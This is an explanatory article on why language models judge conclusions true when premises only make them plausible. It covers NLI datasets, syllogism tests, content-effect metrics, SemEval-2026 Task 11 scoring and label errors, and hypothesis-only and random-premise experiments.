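# Entailment and plausibility: why language models draw conclusions that do not follow from what they were told

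## What is the difference between a conclusion that follows and one that is only likely?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them to summarise reports, answer questions about documents and work out what a set of facts implies. A common error is to assert something that fits the facts, sounds familiar and may be true, but that the facts do not establish. When facts do establish a conclusion, logicians say they entail it. Computer scientists have built tests of entailment for decades, at first with search and question-answering systems in mind.

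A premise is a statement that the model is given to reason from. A conclusion, called the hypothesis in many datasets, is a statement that may or may not follow from the premises. Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every situation in which the premises are true. Glickman and Dagan (2005), in *A Probabilistic Setting and Lexical Cooccurrence Model for Textual Entailment*, take this definition from formal semantics, the study of meaning with the tools of logic. A single counterexample, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, means the premises do not entail the conclusion, however far-fetched the situation is.

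### One premise, three conclusions

The premise "60 of the 100 adults in the trial had less pain after taking the drug" entails that more than half of the adults in the trial had less pain after taking the drug, since 60 is more than half of 100 in any situation. The premise contradicts the claim that none of them did.

"The drug relieves pain in adults" does not follow from the premise, though many readers would conclude it and it may be true. The trial might have enrolled people with fresh back strains whose pain was already fading, so that sixty felt better even though the drug did nothing. Or the drug might have worked, but all hundred volunteers were under thirty and it fails in older people. The premise is true in both situations. To reach the conclusion, a reader has to assume that the drug caused the relief and that the result in these hundred adults holds for adults in general, and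 the premise supports neither assumption.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling a pair of sentences, a premise and a conclusion, as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Neutral means that the premise neither entails nor contradicts the conclusion. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes SNLI, a collection of 570,152 such pairs. Paid workers saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph itself, and wrote one caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as definitely true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possibly true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as definitely false.

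Conclusions labelled neutral can be anything from very likely to very unlikely. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, asked crowd workers to use a slider to rate the probability of SNLI conclusions. One premise, "A man is singing into a microphone", had five conclusions labelled neutral. The workers thought it 95% likely that a man was performing a song, 84% that he was on stage, 14% that he was in a bar, and 0.6% that he was singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium.

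The entailment label is also not always as strict as the definition. SNLI counts "The kid is playing in a baseball game" as entailed by "A boy hits a ball, with a bat", but the workers put its probability at 78%. They were right not to treat it as certain, because a boy can hit a ball in his own garden. Some datasets relax the standard on purpose. *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017) asked annotators whether a conclusion was "very probably" true, which is relevant to later disputes over which answer is correct.

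### Three questions that are easy to run together

For any premise and conclusion, one can ask whether the premise entails the conclusion, how probable the conclusion is given the premise, and how probable it is without the premise. The answers can differ widely, as these invented figures show.

| Premise | Conclusion | Probability without the premise | Probability given the premise | Does the premise entail it? |
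|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pip is a bird | Pip flies | 20% | 90% | No |
| A man is singing into a microphone | Paris is the capital of France | over 99% | over 99% | No |
| The patient tested positive | The patient has the disease | 0.1% | about 2% | No |
| All spider monkeys are elephants, and no elephants are animals | No spider monkeys are animals | near 0% | 100% | Yes |

Pip is one of 200 animals in a zoo. Forty are birds, of which 36 fly and four are penguins. The only other animals that fly are four bats. A visitor who knows nothing else about Pip should put the chance that it flies at 40 in 200. Learning that Pip is a bird should raise that to 36 in 40. This is strong support, so a sensible visitor would expect Pip to fly, and would drop that expectation on learning that Pip is a penguin. This is called default inference. The fact that Pip is a bird still does not entail that it flies,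 because Pip may be one of the four penguins.

The sentence about Paris is different because it was almost certainly true before anyone mentioned the singer. Someone who looks only at the conclusion's probability given the premise will find a figure above 99% and may think the conclusion follows, even though the premise contributed nothing to that figure. Glickman and Dagan guard against this by requiring that a text raise the probability of a conclusion before it counts as support. By their rule, "John was born in France" supports "John speaks French", though it does not strictly entail it, while a text unrelated to France does not support the sentence about Paris.

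Evidence can make a claim much more probable and still leave it too improbable to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a claim's final probability ("firmness") from the change the evidence makes to it ("relevance"), and illustrates the difference with a rare disease. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, and the test catches every case but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people, then about 51 people in 1,000 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. A positive result raises the probability of disease about twentyfold, from 0.1% to about 2%, so the patient is still almost certainly well.

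Entailment is at the top of this scale. If a premise entails a conclusion, the probability of the conclusion given the premise is 100%, however absurd the conclusion looked beforehand, as the spider monkey example shows. A conclusion that is less than certain given the premise is not entailed, however likely it is.

In research on language models, plausibility means how likely a statement is to be true given general knowledge, without using the premise. It comes in degrees, but several studies simplify it to true or false in the real world. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) state in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* that they do this to make plausibility easier to compare with entailment, which has no degrees.

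### Valid arguments and sound ones

An argument consists of premises and a conclusion. It is valid if its premises entail its conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The argument about spider monkeys, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, is valid even though its conclusion is false. If spider monkeys were elephants, and elephants were not animals, then spider monkeys could not be animals. The argument is unsound because both premises are false. "All tigers are mammals; no mammals are insects; so no tigers are insects" has the same form and is sound.

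The reverse case, an invalid argument with a true conclusion, misleads more people. SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, set a task for 2026 on judging validity regardless of plausibility. One of its training examples runs, in simpler words: not all canines are fish; no fish are mammals; therefore all canines are mammals. The premises and conclusion are true, but the argument is invalid. If "canines" is replaced with "lizards", the premises stay true but the conclusion becomes false. The reader accepts the original conclusion only because of what they already know about dogs.

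Validity matters even when the premises are false, because people often reason from statements they doubt. A lawyer works out what a contract requires under the other side's account of events, and a scientist derives a prediction from a theory in order to refute it. Both have to set aside what they believe about the conclusion. The logician Alfred Tarski made this a requirement in 1936, when he wrote that logical consequence "cannot be influenced in any way by empirical knowledge" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*).

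Logicians usually add that validity must depend on form alone, on the pattern of words such as "all", "no" and "not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives a difficult case. If Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son, then Peter is Greg's cousin. Nobody can describe a situation in which the premise is true and the conclusion false, but many logicians decline to call the step deductively valid because it depends on what "cousin" means. NLI datasets do not require entailments to hold by form alone. SNLI, for example, treats the step from dogs in a field to animals outdoors as a model case of entailment, although it also depends on the meanings of words.

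### Syllogisms, and categories with nothing in them

Researchers who want to keep word meaning out of the way often turn to the syllogism, which Aristotle first described. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, and each of these relates two categories in one of four forms:

- All A are B.
- No A are B.
- Some A are B.
- Some A are not B.

Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) give an example in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*. If all bakers are artists and some bakers are chemists, it follows that some artists are chemists. "Some" here means at least one, and possibly all. Bakers appear in both premises but not in the conclusion, which links artists and chemists.

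Each premise can take four forms, so a pair of premises has 16 combinations of forms. Each premise can also put its two categories in either order, which brings the number of possible pairs to 64. Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024) list them all in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*. At least one conclusion follows from 27 of the pairs, and none follows from the other 37.

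Call the shared category B and the others A and C. The 37 barren pairs fail for a handful of reasons:

- Sixteen pairs have "some" or "some are not" in both premises. Some bakers are artists and some bakers are chemists, but these may be different bakers.
- Twelve more have two negative premises, which shut categories out of each other and never connect A with C.
- In seven, neither premise covers every B. All dogs are animals and all cats are animals, and this settles nothing between dogs and cats.
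- Two combine "all B are A" with "some C are not B", or do the same with A and C exchanged. All dogs are animals and some pets are not dogs, but those pets may be animals all the same.

The count of 27 assumes that a conclusion may mention A and C in either order and that every category has at least one member. Five of the 27 pairs have a valid conclusion only under the second assumption. One of them is "no artists are bakers; all bakers are chemists". If there is at least one baker, that person is a chemist and not an artist, so some chemists are not artists. If there are no bakers, both premises can still be true on the modern reading even if every chemist is an artist. Eisape and colleagues report that even when people may assume that bakers exist, they give the correct answer only 3% of the time, and the great majority answer "no artists are chemists". That conclusion does not follow,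 because an artist can be a chemist without being a baker.

Whether "all unicorns are mammals" implies that there are unicorns is a matter of convention. Traditional logic typically assumes that there are. Modern logic reads the sentence as "anything that is a unicorn is a mammal", which is true even if there are none. In *A Syllogistic Probe*, Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested models on the 24 forms of syllogism that traditional logic accepts, of which modern logic accepts only 15. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, always accepted those 15 and always rejected the other nine, so it scored 100% by the modern standard and 62.5% by the traditional one. Meta's older Llama 3.3 70B scored 99% by the traditional standard and 63% by the modern one on English syllogisms about things that exist. Most syllogism datasets assume the traditional standard without stating it, so a model that follows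 modern logic can lose marks for not assuming that a category has members.

### Why a likely continuation need not follow

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of ordinary text. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token the writer used becomes slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and many habits of argument. Nobody marks which sentences follow logically from which others during this stage, though later stages of training reward helpful answers and correct solutions.

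Programs that learn from text learn from what people write, which is a skewed sample of what is true. Glickman and Dagan give the example "His father was born in Italy". Most people with an Italian-born father were born in Italy themselves. But a writer who mentions the father's birthplace usually does so because the child was born somewhere else, and web search results seemed to them to support this. Seeing the sentence in print therefore makes it likely that the child was born outside Italy, even though the fact alone would suggest the opposite.

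Writers also omit what readers can work out for themselves. After "60 of the 100 adults in the trial had less pain after taking the drug", few journalists would add that more than half of them had less pain, but many would write that the drug relieves pain. The unsupported sentence is therefore a more probable continuation than the entailed one.

A model may still learn something about entailment from prediction. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) proves that if speakers avoid telling listeners what they already know, entailment produces a regular pattern in how often one sentence comes after another, and a perfect predictor would capture that pattern. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) sets out the resulting test, which compares the probabilities of sentences and gives a score near zero where one entails the other. The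 proof assumes idealised speakers, whereas real ones repeat themselves in case the listener misheard, as the 2022 paper acknowledges. Even in the ideal case, one has to calculate entailment from several probabilities, and it is not the same as a high probability for the next sentence.

The training text also contains mistakes of logic, like the one about artists and chemists, and a good predictor of human writing will reproduce some of them. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest another cause. Most valid arguments people write down are also sound, because few writers have reason to argue from premises they think false. A model would then seldom meet a valid argument like the one about spider monkeys, and could come to treat "valid" and "true" as much the same thing. They offer this as a conjecture, without evidence from the training data.

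## How can a test tell the two apart?

A test made of ordinary arguments, most of which are sound, cannot show whether a model responds to validity or to plausibility, because a model could score well by accepting every plausible conclusion and rejecting the rest. Test designers therefore include arguments for which this strategy gives the wrong answer. They pair both valid and invalid reasoning with both plausible and implausible conclusions, which produces four kinds of argument. These examples come from Bertolazzi and colleagues, who count true conclusions as plausible and false ones as implausible.

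| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. |
| **Invalid** | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. |

A reader who judges by belief alone answers the top-left and bottom-right cells correctly and the other two incorrectly. The bottom-left cell matters most for false entailment. Its premises would still be true if dogs and canines were two separate kinds of animal, neither of them cats, in which case no dogs would be canines.

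The study used 1,280 syllogisms built from ten sets of three words, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Each of the 64 possible pairs of premises appeared ten times with a true conclusion and ten times with a false one. The researchers kept 384 of the syllogisms (30%) for testing.

A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, since true premises would make the conclusion true. So when a model rejects the argument that some dogs are cats, the cause may be the false conclusion or the false premise that all canines are cats. The bottom-left cell avoids this problem because its premises can be true. Researchers can also replace the premise with an unrelated one and see whether the model's answer changes, as the next section describes.

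### What accuracy hides

Bertolazzi and colleagues told ten models to reply only with "valid" or "invalid". They call this condition zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contains no worked examples, and here the models also had no room to reason in writing. Qwen2.5-32B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024, had an accuracy of 81.62%. This is the plain average of four very different figures:

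- valid, plausible: 100.00%
- valid, implausible: 60.92%
- invalid, implausible: 98.04%
- invalid, plausible: 67.50%

The model called 32.5% of invalid arguments valid when the conclusion was true, but only 2% when it was false. A second model could have the same overall accuracy, 81.62%, with an error rate of about 18% in every category, and its mistakes would be unrelated to belief.

The researchers' content effect score measures the difference. Writing A for the accuracy in a cell:

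CE = ½ × [(A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)) + (A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible))]

For Qwen2.5-32B, the first difference is 100.00 − 60.92 = 39.08 points and the second is 98.04 − 67.50 = 30.54. Their average is 34.81 points, or 0.348 on the paper's scale, which runs from −1 to 1. The score is how much more often the model answers "valid" when the conclusion is true in the real world, averaged over valid and invalid arguments. A model that judged arguments only by whether their conclusions are true would score 1, and a negative score would mean that true conclusions made the model less likely to answer "valid".

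A single score for the content effect still leaves out some information. The table below gives error rates for four of the ten models, calculated from their accuracies, again for one-word answers. A missed entailment is a valid argument that the model called invalid.

| Model | False entailments, true conclusion | False entailments, false conclusion | Missed entailments, true conclusion | Missed entailments, false conclusion | Content effect |
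|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 71.3% | 0.418 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 39.1% | 0.348 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.7% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 27.6% | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.2% | 7.8% | 4.0% | 10.3% | 0.063 |

Qwen2.5-7B has the largest content effect of all ten models, but it accepts fewer invalid arguments with true conclusions than the larger model in its family. Most of its content effect comes from rejecting valid arguments with false conclusions. The false entailment columns therefore show more directly than the content effect how often a model will assert things that do not follow.

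### SemEval-2026 Task 11

The largest public test of this kind is Task 11 of the 2026 SemEval competition, which ran its evaluation in January and early February 2026. It had four subtasks:

1. Judge whether an English syllogism is valid.
2. Do the same when the text also contains irrelevant premises, and pick out the premises that the conclusion needs.
3. Judge validity in twelve languages: English, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Portuguese, Russian, Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.
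4. Judge validity and pick out premises in the same twelve languages.

The organisers supplied training data in English only. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, count 80 pilot syllogisms, 960 for training and 191 in the English test. They quote an item, slightly simplified here: all cars are vehicles; no animal is a car; therefore no animal is a vehicle. The answer key marks it as invalid and plausible. It is invalid because the premises do not rule out an animal being some vehicle other than a car. Each of the four combinations of validity and plausibility makes up between 24.4% and 25.6% of the training set, according to Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*.

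For subtasks 2 and 4, systems had to find the two useful premises in a longer list. In one item, the useful premises are that no circles are three-sided and that all triangles are three-sided, and the rest of the list is about isosceles, scalene and equilateral triangles. The organisers scored the selection with F1, which is high only if a system finds most of the useful premises and adds few others.

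The competition also uses the term "content effect", but defines it differently. Its total content effect is the average of two parts:

- the gap in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, taken separately for plausible and implausible ones and then averaged
- the gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible arguments, taken separately for valid and invalid ones and then averaged

Each gap counts as positive, whatever its sign. For Qwen2.5-32B's accuracies, the total would be 34.8 points, the same as before. The two definitions give different results when a model errs in other ways, as four invented models, all 80% accurate, show.

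| Invented model | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | Content effect, Bertolazzi and colleagues | Content effect, SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by belief | 95 | 65 | 65 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Answers "valid" too readily | 95 | 95 | 65 | 65 | 0 | 15 |
| Does worse on odd content | 95 | 65 | 95 | 65 | 0 | 15 |
| Errs evenly | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

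A program that always answers "valid" has a content effect of 0 by the first definition and 50 by the second. A competition has good reason to penalise such a program, but "content effect" is an odd name for what the second definition measures, because the program ignores content. A SemEval figure of 15 could come from a model that judges arguments by whether their conclusions are believable or from one that ignores content, and the four accuracies are needed to tell which.

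To rank the entries, the organisers divided accuracy by a penalty that grows with the content effect. For the two subtasks on validity alone the formula is

combined score = Acc / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

where ln is the natural logarithm and both quantities are in percentage points. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, report an accuracy of 95.29 and a content effect of 3.21 for their own entry in subtask 1. The logarithm of 4.21 is 1.4375, so the score is 95.29 / 2.4375, or about 39.1. It placed them 19th of 35.

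The penalty grows fastest when the content effect is small. With accuracy held at 100, a content effect of 1 point lowers the score from 100 to 59, while going from 10 points to 20 lowers it by only another 5. The penalty is this severe partly because of the choice of units. If the organisers had written the entry's content effect as a fraction, 0.0321, the entry would have scored 92.

### How much of the effect is chance?

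Kartáč and colleagues noticed that entries with nearly perfect accuracy had combined scores far below 100. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of the subtask 1 leaderboard, on which at least nine teams had a combined score of 100. The twelfth-place entry had an accuracy of 97.91% and a combined score of 95.81. The next entry had a higher accuracy, 99.48%, but a combined score of 57.68.

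On a test of 191 items, 97.91% accuracy means four mistakes and 99.48% means one. The published scores are exactly what would result if the first system made one mistake in each of the four cells. Its accuracies would then be almost equal across cells, which gives its content effect of 0.02. The second system's only mistake lowered one cell by about two points and left the rest perfect, for a content effect of 1.06. The second system therefore ranked below the first, which made four times as many mistakes, although nobody can tell from one mistake whether plausibility caused it.

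Kartáč and colleagues calculated how large a content effect to expect from chance alone. They consider an unbiased model, which has the same probability *a* of answering any item correctly, and a test with N items in each cell.

1. The number of right answers in a cell varies by luck. The standard deviation of the measured accuracy, which is the usual size of its variation, is 100·√(a(1−a)/N) points.
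2. The difference between two cells varies more, by a factor of √2.
3. If one ignores the sign, a difference that varies around zero in a bell curve has an average size of √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation.
4. Multiplying these together gives the expected gap between two cells, 200·√(a(1−a)/(πN)).

SemEval's content effect is the average of four such gaps, so its expected value is the same as that of a single gap. For an unbiased model with 98% accuracy and 48 items in each cell, that value is about 2.3 points. This would give the model a combined score of about 45, less than half that of a perfect system, even though it has no bias. Kartáč and colleagues acknowledge that the bell curve is a poor approximation when accuracy is very close to 100%, but their simulations agreed well with the formula at this test size.

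The team then simulated many unbiased models with accuracies between 50% and 100% and compared the real entries with them. Only four submissions to subtask 1 had a larger content effect than 95% of comparable unbiased models. The others may still be biased, since a test with 48 items per cell will miss a small bias. But for most entries, the part of the ranking that came from the content effect could be noise.

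Muhamad and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge the English syllogisms directly. Its accuracy was 98.43%, its content effect 2.13 and its combined score 45.74. By the same formula, an unbiased model of that accuracy would be expected to show a content effect of 2.0 by chance, so Gemini's 2.13 is no evidence that plausibility affected its answers. Abi Akl and colleagues had one small system that was right 66.49% of the time and scored 26.54, and another that was right 93.19% of the time and scored 27.74. The less accurate system scored nearly as high because its content effect was only 3.50, less than half of what chance alone would be expected to produce in an unbiased system of that accuracy.

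Bertolazzi and colleagues' definition is less exposed to this problem because it keeps the sign of each difference. Chance differences in opposite directions cancel, so an unbiased model scores zero on average, though any single result can still be off by chance. The published percentages imply that each cell held between 75 and 120 items. Treating the items as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.28 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-32B's score of 0.348, and about 0.01 to 0.12 for Qwen3-32B's 0.063. The first interval is well above zero, but the second comes close enough to zero that the effect could be negligible.

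### When the answer key is wrong

Kartáč and colleagues also read through the 21 items, out of the first 500 in the training set, on which their system disagreed with the answer key. In ten of them the key was wrong. One item has the premises that anything that is an animal is flightless and that every bird is an animal, and the conclusion that there are no birds that are not flightless. The conclusion follows, but the key marked the argument invalid. In nine more items, the answer depended on how to read the sentences or which rules of logic to apply. The system was clearly wrong in only two. The 500 items contain at least ten wrong labels, and there could be more, because the team checked only the items where its system and the key disagreed.

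Ten of their system's answers in the test set differed from the answer key. They found no plain errors of this kind among the ten, but six were open to dispute. Some disputes are about ordinary English. For example, "It is not true that any flower is a plant" can mean that no flower is a plant or that not every flower is. If all roses are flowers, it follows from the first reading, but not the second, that some roses are not plants. The answer key uses the first reading, and the system used the second.

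Other disputes come from Aristotle's rules. One training item states that no birds are fish and every bird is an animal, and concludes that some animals are birds. The second premise alone entails the conclusion if birds exist, a traditional assumption that the organisers confirmed to the team. The answer key is therefore wrong by the definition of entailment. It marks the argument invalid because birds appear in both premises and the conclusion, which a proper syllogism doesn't allow.

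The same pattern appears in this test argument: no bikes are cars, and every bike is a vehicle, so some vehicles are bikes. Gemini 3 Flash accepted the argument, and Muhamad and colleagues present this as a typical case of plausibility bias. They argue that the conclusion follows only if one assumes that bikes exist, but the competition makes that assumption, and several of the valid forms in their own lookup table also depend on it. Gemini's answer was therefore correct if the question is whether the premises entail the conclusion.

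Translation can damage items too. Muhamad and colleagues describe an English argument from the multilingual subtask: not every dog is a poodle; every dog is a canine; so some canines are not poodles. The French version uses *chien* for both "dog" and "canine", so the second premise becomes "every dog is a dog" and the conclusion restates the first premise. The argument is still valid, but it no longer tests whether a system can connect three categories.

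A 2% error rate in the labels would hardly matter for a model that is 80% accurate, but it matters a great deal when the leading systems make one mistake or none, because a system has to agree with the disputed labels to get a perfect score.

### Two labels or three

The SemEval test and the one by Bertolazzi and colleagues allow only two answers, valid or invalid, so "invalid" covers both neutral conclusions and contradicted ones. Abi Akl and colleagues quote a SemEval item in which all roses are red, some flowers are not red, and the conclusion is that all flowers are roses. The flowers that are not red cannot be roses, so a model can reject the conclusion by noticing the contradiction. The earlier item about animals and vehicles contains no contradiction, so the model has to recognise that the premises don't settle whether the conclusion is true. An error rate that pools the two kinds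 of item may understate how often a model fills such gaps with what it knows.

The syllogisms of Bertolazzi and colleagues avoid this mixture because all the invalid ones come from the 37 pairs of premises that yield no conclusion. Their premises therefore neither entail nor contradict the conclusion. But the premises alone determine the right answer, so a model that had learnt which 27 pairs yield a conclusion could label every item correctly without reading the conclusion. The test also has no items like the one about animals and vehicles, in which the conclusion is wrong but the premises support a different one.

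Adding a third label can change a model's score even if its underlying probabilities stay the same. Suppose a model gives a neutral item 45% probability of being "entailed", 35% of being "unknown" and 20% of being "contradicted". If it picks the most probable of the three labels, it answers "entailed", which is a false entailment. If the test merges the other two labels into "not entailed", their probabilities add up to 55% and the model gets the item right. Accuracy on a three-label test is therefore not directly comparable with accuracy on a two-label test.

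Leaving out "unknown" does more harm when the remaining labels are "true" and "false", because a neutral conclusion then has no correct label and the model can base its choice on little except plausibility. Adding "unknown" lets the model answer correctly, but false entailments may then fall either because it recognises that the premises leave the question open or because it chooses "unknown" more often for everything. In the second case it will also miss more conclusions that do follow, so a tester has to check the rates of both false and missed entailments.

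The wording of the option also matters. "Unknown" can mean that the premises do not settle the question or that the person answering does not know. If the only premise is that a man is singing into a microphone, the claim that Paris is the capital of France is unknown in the first sense, even though almost everyone knows it is true. "Cannot be determined from the premises" rules out the second reading. Measuring how much the wording affects a particular model requires running the same items with each version.

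Rewording the question can change results even when the labels stay the same. Bertolazzi and colleagues tried three versions of their prompt, one of which asks the model to judge an argument's "logical soundness", a phrase that invites confusion between entailment and plausibility. When models gave one-word answers, most showed similar content effects across the three versions. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, averaged 0.341, with a standard deviation of 0.035. Qwen3-8B varied more, averaging 0.208 with a standard deviation of 0.067.

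The most extreme case is Qwen3-4B when it could reason in writing first. On valid arguments with true conclusions, it scored 100% with the main prompt but averaged 66% over the three prompts, with a standard deviation of 47. Those figures imply that one wording gave almost no correct answers. The model averaged above 96% on each of the other three types of argument, which suggests a problem with how the answers were collected more than a failure of logic. Someone who had tried only that wording could have reported a large bias against true conclusions.

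### What a sound test reports

The number of items and errors in each cell is the most useful result to publish from a test. Readers can use these counts to recalculate every measure discussed so far and can find false entailment directly. If the test includes contradicted conclusions, they need a separate count from neutral ones.

Each rate should come with a confidence interval. The percentages for Qwen2.5-32B come from 39 false entailments among 120 invalid arguments with true conclusions, and 2 among 102 with false conclusions. The 95% intervals are roughly 25% to 41% and 0.5% to 7%, which are too far apart for sampling chance to explain the difference.

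To get an interval for a combined score, one can repeatedly draw a random test set of the same size from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. Kartáč and colleagues did this for their system on the English test. The 95% interval was 92% to 97% for accuracy, but wider for the content effect (2.5 to 10.9) and the combined score (27 to 43). Models tend to get items that use the same set of words right or wrong together. With only ten sets of words, as in the study by Bertolazzi and colleagues, resampling whole sets is therefore safer. Intervals that treat the items as independent, like those above for Qwen2.5-32B, are probably somewhat too narrow.

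Adding items also helps, but slowly. By the formula for chance effects, a test of a model that is 98% accurate needs about 250 items in each cell to bring the expected SemEval content effect down to 1 point, and about 1,000 to bring it down to half a point. Even with many items, the combined score is too sensitive to single mistakes. Kartáč and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 items in all, one mistake by an otherwise perfect system lowers its score by more than 15 points.

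Someone also has to check the labels. A theorem prover, a program that works out mechanically whether a conclusion follows, can do much of this for syllogisms. Kartáč and colleagues used one in their entry and found the ten wrong labels by examining the items where its answer differed from the key. People still need to check sentences that can be read in two ways. Whoever writes the test should also state whether they assume that every category has members.

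A test can also include arguments about made-up categories, such as "All blickets are daxes, and all daxes are wugs, so all blickets are wugs." A model has no background knowledge that makes this conclusion seem true or false, so its accuracy on such arguments serves as a baseline. Comparing its accuracy on other arguments with this baseline shows whether true conclusions make it accept invalid arguments, false conclusions make it reject valid ones, or both.

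## Do models accept a conclusion because they already know it?

A simple way to check whether a system uses the premise is to remove it. Researchers tried this in 2018, when most NLI systems were classifiers, programs that learn to assign labels from thousands of labelled examples. A classifier that is given only the conclusions cannot determine whether they follow from the premises, so on a well-made test it should do no better than a program that gives every item the most common label.

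Always guessing the most common label on SNLI, the dataset of photo captions, is right 34% of the time. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier that saw only the conclusions and was right 69% of the time. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reached 67% with a simpler program that used only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in the conclusions. On MultiNLI, a later dataset whose premises come from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources, the simpler program scored about 53%, against 35% for always guessing the most common label. Poliak and colleagues tested their classifier on ten datasets in all, and it clearly beat this kind of guessing on six.

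### How the conclusions gave the answer away

The crowd workers who wrote SNLI's conclusions fell into habits. For a conclusion that had to be true, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For one that might be true, they added a detail or a motive. When a caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks, for example, one worker wrote that she was doing it to support her family. For contradictions, they often used a negation or said that people were sleeping, which rules out almost any activity in a photograph. Román Jaimes (2025) reports in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* that the phrase "nobody is" appears 1,784 times in SNLI's training conclusions, always in a contradiction.

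The labels are correct despite these clues, since a dog is an animal, but a program can learn the clues and ignore the premise. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the SNLI test into easy items, which their conclusion-only program got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 93% on the easy items and 73% on the hard ones. Because the clues in the hard items tend to mislead, a system that scores 73% on them must be using the premises. But the easy items raised its overall score considerably, to 86.5%.

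*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) tests more directly whether a system that normally sees both the premise and the conclusion relies on the conclusion. The researchers replaced every premise with "Something is happening", from which almost nothing follows. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, still predicted the original label 23.3 percentage points more often on easy items than on hard ones.

Classifiers that see only the conclusion sometimes succeed by using knowledge of the world. One of Poliak and colleagues' datasets covers whether the participants in an event were aware, sentient and so on. Their classifier scored 87% on it, above the best published result for systems that also read the premises. It correctly guessed that experts were sentient and that a campaign was not. These guesses rely on plausibility in the sense defined earlier, whereas the link between "nobody" and contradiction is a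 quirk of how people wrote the dataset. We can't tell from a high conclusion-only score which of the two a classifier has used.

NLI data written by language models has the same flaw to a greater degree. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B nearly the same instructions as the SNLI workers. Classifiers given only the conclusions the models wrote were right 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% on SNLI. The models also repeated themselves more than people did. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 pairs, usually to contradict a caption about something else. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels in a sample and 93% of SNLI's, so checking labels one at a time would not expose the flaw.

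### Random premises

A classifier picks up these clues by training on the dataset. A large language model can also bring in facts from the ordinary text it trained on, and may accept a conclusion because it already holds it to be true. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this attestation bias and looks for it in Meta's LLaMA-65B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B, all now several generations old.

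The experiment used 1,784 pairs of short sentences from the Levy/Holt dataset. The sentences in each pair mention the same two things but connect them with different words. Entailment runs in only one direction. If Google bought YouTube, then Google owns YouTube, but Google could own YouTube without having bought it. The conclusion follows in half of the pairs.

The random-premise test had three steps:

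1. The researchers showed the model the conclusion by itself and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. They could not search the training text, which is often secret and always enormous, so they used the model's answer as a substitute.
2. They replaced the connecting words in the premise with words from another premise, but kept the names. For the conclusion that George Bush is a politician from Texas, the premise that he was governor of Texas became the premise that he resided in Texas.
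3. They asked the model whether the new premise entailed the conclusion. Since a random premise should almost never do so, they counted every "yes" as a false entailment.

GPT-3.5 wrongly labeled a conclusion as entailed 41.3% of the time when it judged the conclusion true and 18.8% of the time when it did not, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. LLaMA and PaLM had been trained only on ordinary text, so the bias cannot come solely from the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

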